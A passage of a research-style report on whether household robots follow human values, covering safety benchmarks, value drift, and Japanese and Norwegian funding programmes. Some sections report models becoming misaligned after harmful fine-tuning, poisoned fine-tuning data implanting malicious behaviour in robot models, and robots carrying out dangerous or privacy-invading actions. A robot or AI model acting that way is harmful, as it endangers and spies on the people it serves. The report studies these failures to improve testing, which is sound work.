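The same thing happened on a real arm running π0, tested with 100 trials per instruction and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. After training on safe tasks, the arm completed 46.0% of safe attempts and 39.6% of dangerous ones. When the training also included examples of refusing, it completed 47.4% of safe attempts and 0.4% of dangerous ones. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs that looked alike, which suggests the models had partly learned what dangerous scenes look like rather than why they are dangerous.

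This doesn't show that safety training wears off, because the researchers did not first teach the models to refuse and then test whether they still refused after learning new chores. They suspect that training on actions can suppress safety knowledge a model already has. They point out that a separate vision-language model recognised many of the hazards, but that is weak evidence of what the robot's own model knew. A direct test would be to train a robot to respect privacy, teach it several harmless chores and then repeat the privacy tests in familiar and unfamiliar homes.

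The experiment suggests another explanation for the laundry robot's lower privacy score. Suppose the robot heads for an occupied bedroom in 20% of the tests, both before and after the update, and fails a test if it gets inside. At first it is so clumsy that it gets through the doorway on only 20% of those attempts, so it fails 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the tests. After three chores it gets through on 95% of them and fails 19% of the tests. Its pass rate falls from 96% to 81%, although it has forgotten nothing. Replaying old recordings won't help much if the robot never learned to stay out of occupied bedrooms.

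Engineers can tell the two explanations apart by pairing each privacy test with one in which the bedroom is empty and entering is fine. If the original robot often failed to enter the empty room, its 96% was partly due to clumsiness.

### Drift or a change of mind

A lower score can also mean that the test is out of date. For example, the residents may have had a baby and now want the robot to look into the nursery at night, which the old test counts as an intrusion. The robot's makers can check by asking the residents to judge the test situations again and scoring both the original and the updated robot against the new answers. The figures below are invented.

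| What happened | Updated robot, old answers | Original robot, new answers | Updated robot, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drifted | 81% | 96% | 81% |
| The residents changed and the robot followed | 81% | 80% | 95% |

Unlike the old answers, the new ones can be used to distinguish these cases, provided that the makers kept a copy of the original model and asked everyone affected. A parent may change the rule for the nursery but not for the lodger's room.

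Tzeng and Dignum argue that AI systems should allow for changes in human values. In their account, culture and experience shape people's values, values shape behaviour, and behaviour in turn reshapes values. A system with a fixed objective will therefore come to serve values that people no longer hold, even if it passed every check when it was new. For instance, as concern for the environment grows, a system may need to put sustainability ahead of other values. A household robot might then run the washing machine at a lower temperature, even if some stains remain.

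They also argue that systems should judge alignment over long periods, because people make short-term compromises. Someone who cares about the environment may drive to work in a storm and make up for it by giving up a car trip at the weekend. Judging over long periods makes sense for emissions, which add up across journeys, but less sense for privacy, because nights without an intrusion don't make up for a night with one. Limits on average cost have the same problem.

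The paper is a position paper and tests none of this. It also says that robot vacuum cleaners needn't take account of users' values, which seems hasty for one that carries a camera around a bedroom. But its main claim is hard to deny for a robot that stays with a family for ten years, since a child will become a teenager in that time and may want the robot to knock before entering.

A robot may help cause the change it then adapts to. If it keeps coming in despite residents' objections, they may stop objecting because it doesn't help. Updating the robot on their new answers would make its bad behaviour the standard. Asking people why they changed their minds would help, as would asking guests who aren't yet used to the robot.

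### Teaching a robot bad conduct

An adaptable robot can also learn from someone with bad intentions. An owner could train it to look into the lodger's room every evening, and the robot might treat this like any other change in the household's values. Tzeng and Dignum partly accept this objection, warning that temporary deviations may become permanent and that less human control raises the risk of straying from the intended values.

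A small share of harmful training data can erode a model's values. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model on questions about photographs of faces, some with racist answers. When 10% of the examples were harmful, the model's misalignment score on unrelated images rose from 1.37 to 39.12 out of 100. The scores came from another language model and counted only the worst of three answers to each question, so they overstate how misaligned the model's typical answers were. Later training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but did not remove it.

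Other results are more encouraging. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment a language model had learned from insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the intended task before they become misaligned, so developers can stop training in between. On GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

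These remedies address misalignment that arises as a side effect of training. They won't stop an owner who wants the robot to spy, because spying is then the task being trained, and stopping training early only makes the robot less skilled at it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* notes that someone who sends poisoned data to a fine-tuning service can implant malicious behaviour in a robot's model without access to all its weights.

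The objection is a good reason to limit what a household can teach the robot, but not to stop the robot from learning. The owner could freely change its routes, its schedule and how it folds towels. A change that reduces somebody's protection would need that person's agreement, and the hard rules against serious intrusions would stay outside the learned model.

### Checking each change before use

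RoboSAPIENS, a three-year European research project coordinated by Aarhus University, aims to let robots adapt to large, unforeseen changes without becoming unsafe. It builds on an established design called MAPE-K, in which a system monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses what has changed, plans an adaptation and executes it, using shared knowledge at each step.

The project adds two safeguards, according to *RoboSAPIENS*, a page that the Norwegian university NTNU based on the project proposal. The first checks the safety and performance of a planned adaptation. The second, a "trustworthiness checker", monitors the adaptation loop itself. Some checks take place on a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the robot. The project also plans to address catastrophic forgetting and distribution shift.

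Four case studies are meant to test the approach:

- a robot that takes laptops apart for remanufacturing and adapts to parts in different conditions
- a fleet of mobile robots that copes with new floor plans and with robots joining or leaving
- a model that predicts a research ship's motion after changes such as a longer hull
- a system that reassesses the risks to people working beside robots on an assembly line

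The laptop study could also serve an environmental goal, since remanufacturing keeps old machines in use. These are aims rather than results, and the checks concern safety, robustness and performance. If the laundry robot adapted its route, a digital twin could show that the robot wouldn't hit the bed, but the check would reject the route for disturbing the sleeper only if privacy were one of its conditions.

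### What a new chore costs

Zhu and colleagues report their data and computation in unusual detail. People recorded 500 demonstrations for each one-armed task and 300 for each two-armed one, 4,000 in all, which took up 35 gigabytes. If a demonstration takes a minute, recording 500 takes more than eight hours. Few households would do that to teach a robot one chore, so manufacturers will probably record the demonstrations and share the result among many homes.

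Training ran on eight data-centre GPUs, with 4,000 steps for the first task and 5,000 for each later one, including replay. Retraining from scratch after every task, at 4,000 steps for each task learned so far, would take 60,000 steps over five tasks instead of 24,000. Over fifty tasks, it would take 5.1 million instead of 249,000. Replay therefore takes fewer training steps than retraining, as well as making learning more stable, but this experiment did not test whether it still works after fifty tasks.

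Protecting good behaviour may need less data than teaching a skill. In a version of Alssum and colleagues' maths experiment where a tenth of the training data was harmful, cutting the stored safety examples from 250 to 50 raised harmful compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%. The refusal training in *HazardArena* used as many refusals as ordinary demonstrations, but a program generated the refusals. Feedback from physical trials takes more work to collect, because someone has to run the robot and deal with any damage.

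Zhu and colleagues report the hardware and the number of steps but not the electricity used, which can't be calculated from the number of steps alone. A developer who claims that a robot's learning is environmentally sustainable would need to measure the electricity used to learn each new chore, including failed training runs, and compare it with whatever doing the chore saves.

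## Testing whether a robot follows values

The laundry robot's 96% pass rate on privacy tests was invented, and no published test seems able to produce a real one for a robot working in a home. Existing tests cover parts of the problem. To keep out of an occupied bedroom, for example, a robot must recognise that someone's privacy is at stake, choose a suitable action, follow any priority the household has stated, and then steer along the hall.

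Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a benchmark, built around the Safe-Thor simulator, that scores perception, planning and execution separately on 1,350 hazardous tasks. Many agents noticed the hazards but still planned and acted unsafely. From a single overall score, an engineer could not have known whether to improve perception or planning.

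### Choosing between values in generated homes

*ROBOTVALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) is the most direct test of how models choose between values. Each of its 8,707 scenes consists of an image of a home from the robot's viewpoint, a short text about the task and the household, and a list of about seven actions (59,612 in all). In one example, an older woman struggles on her way to the bathroom while her husband is in the yard. The robot could help her, stay nearby or call her husband, and none of these is simply correct.

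Han and colleagues used language models to write the scenes. To keep the scenes varied, they based each one on the details of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries. One respondent was a 53-year-old Libyan woman who works part time and lives with older in-laws. A model then proposed 17 actions for each scene, each meant to favour a different value, and later checks removed duplicates and implausible actions. An image generator drew the moment of decision.

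The value labels came from the simulated reactions mentioned earlier, which a language model also marked as supportive, opposed, mixed or neutral. Each label was a specific description of the one value that the action put first, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted these labels into Schwartz's ten values and into ten household robot norms.

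The norms come from Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), who used household scenarios to study what people expect of a robot when its norms conflict. They found that people expect a robot to finish its task and also to follow norms that depend on the context. Their ten norms are safety, consideration for feelings, privacy, security of sensitive information, efficiency, compliance with social rules, obedience to the owner's commands, accommodation of people's behaviour, honesty, and loyalty to the owner's interests.

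Han and colleagues began with 16,000 scenes and kept 54% of them. GPT-5.4-mini did most of the filtering by answering yes-or-no questions, and people removed another 1,366 scenes in a final check of the images. The model's answers scored between 0.88 and 0.98 for agreement with labels that two people had settled on, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Ten VLMs used in robotics each chose an action in every scene five times, with the options shuffled. Han and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a score for each norm. Safety was one of the two highest-scoring norms for all ten models, and accommodation was for four. Privacy and security had the two lowest scores for every model. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, scored +0.70 on safety and −0.83 on privacy. These scores imply that it would choose a safety action over a privacy action about 82% of the time.

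Preferring safety to privacy can be reasonable, and most people would want a robot to enter a bedroom if it heard someone choking. But the instructions for generating the scenes asked for only low to moderate safety concerns, so the models often gave up privacy to avoid fairly small risks. It is hard to say whether 82% is too high without knowing what the residents of such homes would choose.

### Following a stated priority

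Han and colleagues also told the models which norm to put first. The 80% error rate mentioned earlier is for norms that conflicted with a model's default choice. A model choosing at random would also be wrong about 80% of the time, while one that ignored the instruction and always repeated its default would be wrong every time. The average could therefore come from models that obeyed in one scene out of five and otherwise kept to their defaults, or from models whose choices became random when they were given the instruction.

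A model may make these errors because it fails to recognise which action serves privacy, or because it recognises the action and still chooses another. To tell these causes apart, Han and colleagues showed the models one action at a time and asked which of the ten norms that action put first. The table gives the range across the ten models, using the 10,073 scenes that remained before the manual image check.

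| Norm the model was told to prioritise | Chose a right action | Identified an action's norm |
|---|---|---|
| Same as its default | 40–51% | 52–59% |
| In conflict with its default | 7–17% | 35–50% |

A choice counted as wrong here if the model didn't pick the same action in at least three of the five runs, which is probably why the figures for conflicts are below 20%. The models were mediocre at identifying norms, but their accuracy at this fell by only 8 to 17 percentage points in conflicts, while their accuracy at choosing actions fell by 30 to 41 points. So failure to recognise the norm explains some of the errors, and difficulty overriding the default seems to explain much of the rest.

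The models also did better when the researchers stated the specific value behind an action instead of a broad norm, choosing correctly in 16% to 31% of conflicts. A household may therefore get better results from "don't disturb my father while he's resting" than from "prioritise privacy", although neither would be reliable.

Training raised the score much further. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on 11,942 examples, and its accuracy when the norm conflicted with its default rose from 11.2% to 60.9% on scenes it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy when the norm matched its default fell slightly, from 45.5% to 44.0%. The training and test scenes came from the same process, so some of the gain may come from the model learning how that process words privacy actions.

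The number of options also affects the result. A version of the benchmark called *RobotValues* gave models only two actions per scene. There, stated priorities did steer the models' choices, and the models only sometimes failed to override their defaults. By default, they also neglected compliance with social rules. A manufacturer could therefore describe a similar planner as mostly steerable or mostly unsteerable, depending on how many actions the test offers.

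### Recognising physical danger

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduces ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests whether models can tell a safe action from an unsafe one. Sermanet and colleagues built it from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes, and used text and image generation to produce more situations. The benchmark covers about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

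Injury reports describe accidents that a designer might never imagine. They also limit what the benchmark can cover, because hospitals record scalds and falls but not a guest's feeling of being watched while undressing. A high score is therefore evidence about physical safety and much weaker evidence about privacy or dignity.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google's report on its robot models, scores models by the share of their yes-or-no safety judgements that match people's. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini Robotics-ER, the robot model built for physical reasoning, scored about the same. Both improved when they used a written constitution. Sermanet and colleagues had a model write such constitutions by summarising rules that would prevent the undesirable situations in the data. Automatic amendments to both generated and human-written constitutions raised agreement with people.

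A model can have high overall accuracy and still accept every bad request. Suppose residents object to 50 out of 1,000 requests because those requests would send the laundry robot into an occupied bedroom. A model that classified all 1,000 as acceptable would match the residents' judgments 95% of the time. The test should therefore report separately how many bad requests the model accepts and how many good ones it refuses.

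The successor, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). Its creators turned injury reports and safety constraints into realistic images and videos, including, according to *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. The benchmark has three parts:

- judging the risk and severity of an injury from text, images or video
- obeying limits that apply to a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use
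- recognising a danger as it develops in a video

The second part comes closest to testing whether a robot follows a stated priority. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, every major model broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and visual input together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all since replaced by newer versions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* reports that extra training to reason about constraints produced the best results at the time. It also reports that performance differed between text and other formats, so a text test may be misleading about a robot that works from video.

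*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced Google's latest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. The test measures whether a model refuses unsafe calls to the software that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. Parada calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far, citing its results on following safety constraints and detecting people nearby. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also claims significant gains on both. Parada's announcement gives no scores and refers readers to a technical report. Google is reporting results for its own model, so they need independent confirmation.

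### Hazardous chores and unequal treatment

ASIMOV mostly tests judgements, whereas *SafeAgentBench* (2024) tests whether agents that run on language models will plan and carry out dangerous chores in a simulated home. It has 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones for comparison. Some instructions are openly dangerous, such as putting bread on a stove and switching it on, while others are worded more abstractly, so the agent has to recognise the hazard itself. The researchers tested nine agent designs, each with four language models. They scored them by what happened in the simulator and by using a language model to assess the plan.

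The safe tasks help distinguish caution from incompetence, as an empty bedroom does for the laundry robot. The second scoring method is also useful because a simulator may not model the harm a plan would cause.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adapted the benchmark to agents that learn from their own experience. The agents practised on 269 harmless tasks and were then tested on 269 new, hazardous ones. A similar design would suit the laundry robot, provided its makers also tested it before it began practising.

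A robot can also treat some people worse than others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models for direct discrimination on tasks such as deciding how close a robot should come to someone, what facial expression it should show, and whom it should rescue or help at home. It also tested safety in context, because language models can produce content that incites violence, harassment or theft. The paper concludes that developers urgently need routine, comprehensive risk assessments before they use language models to control robots.

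Unlike most tests of values, tests for discrimination don't require agreement on the right behavior, such as how close a robot should come to a sleeper. A researcher can describe the same bedroom twice, changing only whether the person asleep is the owner's sister or a foreign lodger, and check that the robot treats both the same way. The method fails if the characteristic being changed is relevant to how the robot should act, as age may be if one sleeper is a baby. It also can't detect a robot that treats everyone equally badly, for example by walking in on every sleeper.

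Discrimination can begin with perception. The same paper cites earlier work in which a robotics algorithm recognised images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people. If the laundry robot's vision system had this fault, the robot would intrude on Black residents more often, even with a planner that treated everybody alike. A test that described the sleeper in words would miss this fault.

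### People and physical robots

Studies with people can show that no single setting for a robot's behaviour is right for everyone. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018) describes an experiment in which Arab and German participants placed a robot at the distance they considered appropriate for conversation. The German participants placed it farther away. A benchmark with only one correct distance would penalise a robot for behaving as one of the groups preferred.

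The same paper reports that people tend to prefer robots that follow their own culture's norms. In one experiment, a robot's communication style also affected how often people took its advice. These findings are a reason to be careful with questionnaires that ask whether people like or trust a robot, because a polite robot could win its owner's trust while recording everyone in the house.

Tests on physical robots are still small. The HazardArena experiment used a real arm but didn't test choices between values. Han and colleagues tried their fine-tuned model on two photographs from a camera mounted on a robot arm. In one, cleaning a table might have disturbed a sleeping person, and the model chose not to clean when told to prioritise privacy. Its accuracy on the two photographs was 42.9%, up from 21.4% before fine-tuning. These percentages are consistent with 6 and 3 correct answers out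 of 14, far too few to show that the training works outside generated images. The test ended when the model chose, so the arm didn't have to carry out the choice.

### From a score to a claim about values

| Test | What the model receives | What it produces | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A generated image, a short text and a list of actions | A choice | Against labels from simulated reactions |
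| *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* | Scenes and injury-based situations | A safety judgement | Against people's judgements |
| *SafeAgentBench* | An instruction in a simulated home | A plan carried out in simulation | By the outcome and a language model's verdict |

None of these tests moves a physical robot, so a good score alone does not show that a robot follows human values at home.

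The first problem is whether a model's choice depends on the scene at all. Han and colleagues repeated their default test with the image and text removed, leaving only the list of actions. The scores changed, but safety still scored highest and privacy and security were still among the lowest. They see this as a sign that the preference is stable. But it also means that much of the preference doesn't depend on who is in the room. The working definition of value-following requires actions to depend on such facts. A better test would use pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the bed is occupied, and give credit only if the model's choice changes when it should.

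A list of actions also gives the model hints. If one option is "wait in the hall until she wakes up", the model learns from the list that somebody is asleep and that waiting might be appropriate. In a real hallway, it would have to notice the sleeper and think of waiting by itself. Researchers could ask for an action in the model's own words, but they would then have to judge thousands of different answers, probably with another language model.

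Generated scenes leave out much of what makes homes difficult for robots. The instructions for Han and colleagues' benchmark required each dilemma to be understandable from a single image, and the accompanying text supplied relevant facts that the image could not show. This makes the test fair to the models, but a robot outside a closed door with a guest behind it has neither a clear image nor a note explaining the situation. The researchers acknowledge that their images may not capture the visual complexity, sensor noise and interactions of real homes, but say that collecting real scenes on this scale would mean photographing families in private moments. Privacy is a good reason to use generated images in an early test, but a weaker reason to sell a robot without testing it in any real homes.

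Where models served as judges, the automatic filters agreed well with two human annotators, but the annotators checked only whether a scene was plausible and whether a label fitted the simulated reactions. Nobody checked those reactions against the views of real residents. The prompt that produced the reactions also required every action to be defensible from at least one person's point of view, and discouraged portraying any action as clearly inferior. This keeps the dilemmas balanced, but in a real household everyone might hate one of the options.

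The hardest problem is scoring a choice when people disagree about what is right. Han and colleagues avoid part of this problem by describing default choices as preferences, without marking them right or wrong. When they state a priority, they count any action labelled with that priority as correct. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can be steered, but it measures obedience to whoever states the priority. For example, if the owner tells the robot to put efficiency ahead of the lodger's privacy, walking in on the lodger counts as correct.

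Robot tests could be improved by following *CLASH*, which tests language models on 345 high-stakes dilemmas from 3,795 individual perspectives and covers ambivalence, discomfort and changes in a person's values over time. A robot test built this way could check whether the model can tell what the lodger and the owner would each accept, and whether it recognises that either of them is undecided. It could also give the model credit for asking them both. Somebody would still have to decide what the robot should do if they never agreed.

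A robot's good choice protects people only if the robot carries it out. If a planner chose the right route on 90% of trips and the movement policy followed the plan on 85% of those, the robot would take the right route on only 76.5% of trips. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, argues for a similar reason that evaluation has to move into physical space. It adds that resetting a simulator after a failure doesn't demonstrate physical recovery. For example, if a robot wakes someone at night, a reset puts the simulated person back to sleep, when a real person might lie awake until morning.

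Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each safeguard has holes, but together they prevent accidents. The company doesn't claim that one test is sufficient, and on this view a benchmark only has to find the holes in one slice. This argument is persuasive for collisions, since a force limit can still protect someone after the planner makes a mistake. It is less persuasive for privacy, because a robot that films a guest from the doorway may break no speed, force or distance limit.

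A benchmark can still be useful for rejecting robots. Suppose 20% of robots would respect privacy in a real home, and that 95% of those pass a written test, along with 60% of the others. Passing raises the chance that a robot would respect privacy only from 20% to 28%, while failing lowers it to 3%. This works only if robots fail because of how they behave rather than because of the test's format. Findings differed between tests with two actions and tests with about seven, so even a failure needs checking.

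### What a test over months would need

A physical test would have to last long enough for rare failures to appear. Suppose the makers of the laundry robot want to show, with 95% confidence, that it intrudes on fewer than 1% of trips when the bedroom is occupied. If the trips are independent, they need 299 such trips in a row without an intrusion. If the robot makes one trip a day and the bedroom is occupied on 40% of trips, this would take about two years in one home, or a little over five weeks in twenty homes.

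Testing in twenty homes would also be better than testing in one because trips in the same flat are not fully independent. The robot may succeed there every night because of a squeaky door or a bright landing. The sample should therefore include households with different layouts, lighting, routines and ideas of privacy.

Even a 1% failure rate would be unacceptable for a serious failure, such as filming someone in bed. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 occupied trips without a failure, or roughly a year in 200 homes. Manufacturers would probably have to combine home trials with staged ones, using actors or mannequins to create dangerous and embarrassing situations more often than they arise naturally.

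The researchers would also need a record of who was in the room from a source other than the robot, because a robot that mistakes a sleeping person for a heap of bedding will log a successful trip through an empty room. Cameras in the bedroom would provide that record, but they would also invade the residents' privacy, which is the harm under study. A pressure sensor under the mattress and a contact switch on the door would reveal much less, and residents could add a short diary.

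Before the trial, each person should say what they would accept from the robot, because they may later adjust their standards to whatever it does. They should answer privately, since guests and lodgers may not want to contradict the owner. The test should include occupied and empty bedrooms, and some evenings when a resident changes the rules. If two residents want incompatible things, the researchers can't mark either preference as correct, but they could check whether the robot notices the conflict and asks the residents about it.

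The robot will probably change during the trial as well, so the makers should repeat the staged tests after each update. They should also test the permissions that apply in each home. *ARC* argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient because it doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *ARC* promotes its own framework to fill that gap, but the point holds for home robots, because a robot may be allowed to enter the nursery in one flat but not in the next.

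Finally, the researchers have to track how the residents change their own behavior around the robot. People who share a home with a clumsy robot may start locking their doors, going to bed later or carrying the laundry themselves. Intrusions would then fall over the months even though the robot had not become more considerate.

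## How national research programmes pursue value-following robots

Testing robots for months in dozens of homes would be expensive, and a manufacturer has little reason to pay for a trial that might make its own product look bad. Public research money could pay for these trials instead. Several governments already fund work on robots run by learned models. Their calls for proposals are a fair guide to how much these governments care about human values, because applicants write their plans to match the calls.

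Neither the Japanese calls nor the Norwegian programme discussed below uses the term "value-following" or an obvious equivalent, and searching for the word "value" alone is misleading. In *フィジカルAIシステムの研究開発* (2025), a policy proposal on "physical AI" from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, the Japanese word for value mostly refers to what robots are useful for, such as performing tasks accurately, working with people or coping with harsh surroundings. The roboticist Tetsuya Ogata supervises one of the agency's research areas. His slides for applicants, *実環境知能システムを実現する基礎理論と基盤技術の創出* (Ogata, 2026), use the word for a person's values once, in a point about researchers from different disciplines understanding one another.

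The closest wording to "value-following robots" comes from China. In a workshop talk that 陆 and colleagues summarise, Yang Yaodong spoke of a model's ability to follow human values of its own accord. No funder seems to have adopted this as a goal.

### Japan pays for adaptable robots

Japan's science ministry, MEXT, chooses broad strategic objectives, and the funding agency JST turns them into research areas that scientists can apply to. One of the objectives for 2025 concerns AI with a body. In *Research and Development in intelligent systems that flexibly responds to real-world environments*, MEXT hopes for robots that can respond to changes around them and help with labour shortages, but it does not mention human values.

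JST runs two research areas under this objective. CREST gives each team up to ¥300 million (very roughly 2 million US dollars) in direct costs over at most five and a half years. PRESTO gives younger researchers up to ¥40 million per proposal over at most three and a half years.

JST's CREST call, *Fundamentals and Core Technologies for Embodied AI*, covers AI models that adapt to real environments, their integration with bodies and motors, and the networks and software that support them. JST wants systems that respond "flexibly and safely" to unpredictable situations. In the call, JST also mentions "reliability and social acceptability" as aspects of working in real environments, but it defines neither term and does not discuss human values.

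Some of the technical topics would still help a robot follow values. JST invites work on continual learning, handling uncertainty and interpreting ambiguous language from context. A laundry robot that can interpret ambiguous language might understand that "not in there" means the bedroom, and only while the guest is asleep. It would still need a reason to give weight to the guest's privacy when nobody has told it to.

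Social acceptability is also a poor substitute for following values. Whether people will put up with a robot depends on its looks, its price and what they know about it. An owner may accept a robot that films her lodger, and the lodger may accept it too because he doesn't know it is filming him. If he found out and objected, the robot would become less acceptable even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

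PRESTO comes closer to addressing a specific value, privacy. In the call *Fundamental Innovation for Real-World Intelligent Systems*, JST asks for theories and algorithms that protect private information collected by devices in the real world, and for better security for robots. This is useful, but it begins after the robot has collected the information. A robot that filmed the sleeping guest would still have intruded on his privacy, even if it encrypted the video and no hacker ever saw it.

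The advisers for both areas come mainly from technical fields. JST lists eight for CREST and ten for PRESTO, with posts in robotics, computing, control, neuroscience and media design, among others. None of the listed posts is in ethics, law or social science. Their posts are weak evidence about their priorities, since engineers can care a great deal about values, but few of the advisers are likely to have been trained to ask what a value requires of a robot.

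### The first Japanese projects

Ogata lists five CREST projects chosen in 2025. If each received the normal maximum funding, the total would be ¥1.5 billion. One team is building a laboratory in which AI does drug research, and another wants robots to learn highly skilled work. A third is developing touch and proximity sensors for robots with different bodies. A fourth project is called MORAL, but its title describes a robot foundation model in which "the body thinks" and does not refer to ethics.

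The fifth project, RAISE, runs from financial year 2025 to 2030 under Koh Hosoda of Kyoto University. Hosoda (2025) explains in *Soft Robotics x AI* that current AI methods for robots need huge amounts of data, computation and electricity, whereas animals learn to move with small brains and little energy. He attributes this partly to their soft bodies, which handle some of what a rigid robot would have to compute. A soft gripper, for example, can fit itself around a cup without calculating the position of every finger.

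RAISE is relevant to sustainable learning because it may reduce the resources needed for learning and because Hosoda wants robots to keep adapting over long periods. He also wants them to work "robustly, flexibly, and safely". Softness can make a robot physically safer, since a padded arm does less damage when it bumps into somebody, but it does not protect privacy. A soft laundry robot that entered the bedroom would intrude on the sleeper as much as a hard one.

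The five teams have been working for about a year, so it is too early to judge their results. The next group starts in October 2026 and can run until March 2032, so the programme could still take on a project about values.

### What Japan's own policy analysts recommended

JST's policy proposal of May 2025 goes much further than its calls. The agency's think tank, the Center for Research and Development Strategy, wrote it after interviewing specialists and holding a workshop. It sets out four research challenges: building robots that adapt to the real world, studying how bodies shape intelligence, making robots safe, and examining the effects of robots through the humanities and social sciences.

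Under the last heading, JST describes privacy risks that closely resemble the laundry robot's. Some household robots automatically explore every area they can reach in a new home, then upload their recordings to the manufacturer. Attackers can take over a robot's camera without the owner noticing. People who live with a humanlike robot may also feel that it is always watching them. JST concludes that designers should consider from the start how to reconcile convenience and safety with people's freedom to decide for themselves.

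JST warns that a robot that looks and behaves like a person could affect people's values and decisions, for better or worse, and calls for careful study of how closely robots should resemble people. This adds to the risk, described earlier, that a robot adapts to changes in its household's values that the robot itself caused.

JST's analysts are concerned about legal responsibility for robots that continue to learn after sale. Traditional negligence law asks whether the person who caused the harm could have foreseen it, and a developer can't foresee everything such a robot will do. They worry that unclear rules could discourage research, and mention compensation funds and insurance as possible remedies. Insurance would pay for an injury such as a broken hip, but it is less clear how it would help a guest whose privacy the robot had invaded.

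JST discusses AI alignment in one paragraph. It says the idea also applies to physical AI and includes making rules and adjusting to culture as well as technical control. It expects alignment to play a central role in future work on ethical, legal and social issues, but it does not turn this into a research project that would show engineers what to build or test.

A short passage in the safety chapter may be more useful. The analysts call for explanations and transparency to keep robots' behaviour predictable and acceptable to people as it changes through learning. A funder could turn this into a research question. For instance, a team could update a household robot, ask the residents to predict what it will now do at the bedroom door, and compare their predictions with what it does.

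According to JST, Japan has done little of this so far because scholars who study the social effects of AI and robots depend mainly on individual grants at the basic research stage, no system carries their findings into engineering projects, and regulators tend to react after a product appears. JST proposes building ethical and social concerns into the design from the earliest research, an approach known as "by design".

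But JST doesn't fully follow its own advice in the proposal. For its new basic research programme, it recommends that roboticists collaborate with specialists in AI, systems engineering, cognitive science, brain science, anatomy and mathematics. The list is open-ended, but it names no ethicists, lawyers or social scientists. The first phase of the proposed timetable also centres on theory and component technologies, while practical research on ethics and acceptance comes in the next phase, alongside field tests. By then a team may have chosen its sensors, recorded its training data and fixed its reward function. If residents object to a camera then, removing it could mean retraining the whole model.

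The CREST call resembles the technical half of the proposal. Adaptable models and the link between body and intelligence became research topics, but safety and social research, the part of the proposal about values, did not become topics of their own. JST's analysts gave the ministry their findings while it was preparing the objective and published the proposal afterwards, so the difference does not show that the ministry discarded half of a finished plan.

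Japan also has a much longer-term programme, Moonshot, which the Cabinet Office oversees. Its Goal 3 is to create robots by 2050 that learn and act by themselves and live alongside people. Of the two projects JST mentions, one uses teams of construction machines for disaster recovery. The other aims to give everyone a smart robot for life and has produced AIREC, a compact humanoid for research. A robot that stays with someone for life would have to deal with changing values more than almost any other machine. "Living alongside people" is a vague standard for that, because a machine could meet it while ignoring what those people care about.

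A separate Cabinet Office programme on robots that cooperate with people includes the development of rules in its title. It is due to run from the 2023 to the 2027 financial year.

The analysts see the Japanese public's ease with robots as an advantage, citing the early spread of pet robots, friendly robots in cartoons and relatively high acceptance of robots in care and education. This ease probably does make robots easier to introduce, but it could also lead people to overlook conflicts over values, since those comfortable with a robot may not think to ask what it records.

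### Norway gives ethics its own work package

The Norwegian government set aside at least 1 billion kroner over five years for AI research, according to the Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment*. The council chose six centres from 50 applications, each receiving up to 200 million kroner (very roughly 20 million dollars). One is the Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI, led by Kostas Alexis at the university NTNU.

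The centre wants to develop a general science of embodied AI for robots that fly, walk, drive and swim. NTNU's *Research and innovation* lists five secondary objectives: perception, navigation, manipulation, common-sense planning, and designing a robot's body and "brain" together. Ethics has its own work package, WP10, but is not one of the secondary objectives. The University of Oslo leads WP10, which is to work towards "ethical, safe and responsible" development and use.

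A separate work package gives ethicists a budget and a leader, which the Japanese calls do not guarantee, and lets them criticise a design they did not build. But everyone else may then treat values as Oslo's responsibility. If WP10 produces guidelines in the fifth year, the engineers will already have made most of the decisions the guidelines cover.

In another of the centre's packages, also led by the University of Oslo, a program "evolves" robot bodies. It tries out many designs in simulation and develops those whose control policies perform best. The performance measure works like a reward, so anything it leaves out has no influence on the body. If researchers evolved a laundry robot only for fast delivery, it might develop a tall mast with a wide-angle camera to help it find its way, which would also give it an excellent view of every bed. A shorter robot could score higher if the ethicists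 helped to define good performance. NTNU does not mention any such collaboration between the two packages.

NTNU's *Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI* is more specific about work. It promises that advanced robots will support human labour rather than replace it, and that they will help remote and rural regions. Someone could check the promise about labour, for example by counting jobs at a fish farm before and after the robots arrive. It may be hard to keep, because the centre also hopes to raise productivity, and a company that buys its robots will make its own staffing decisions.

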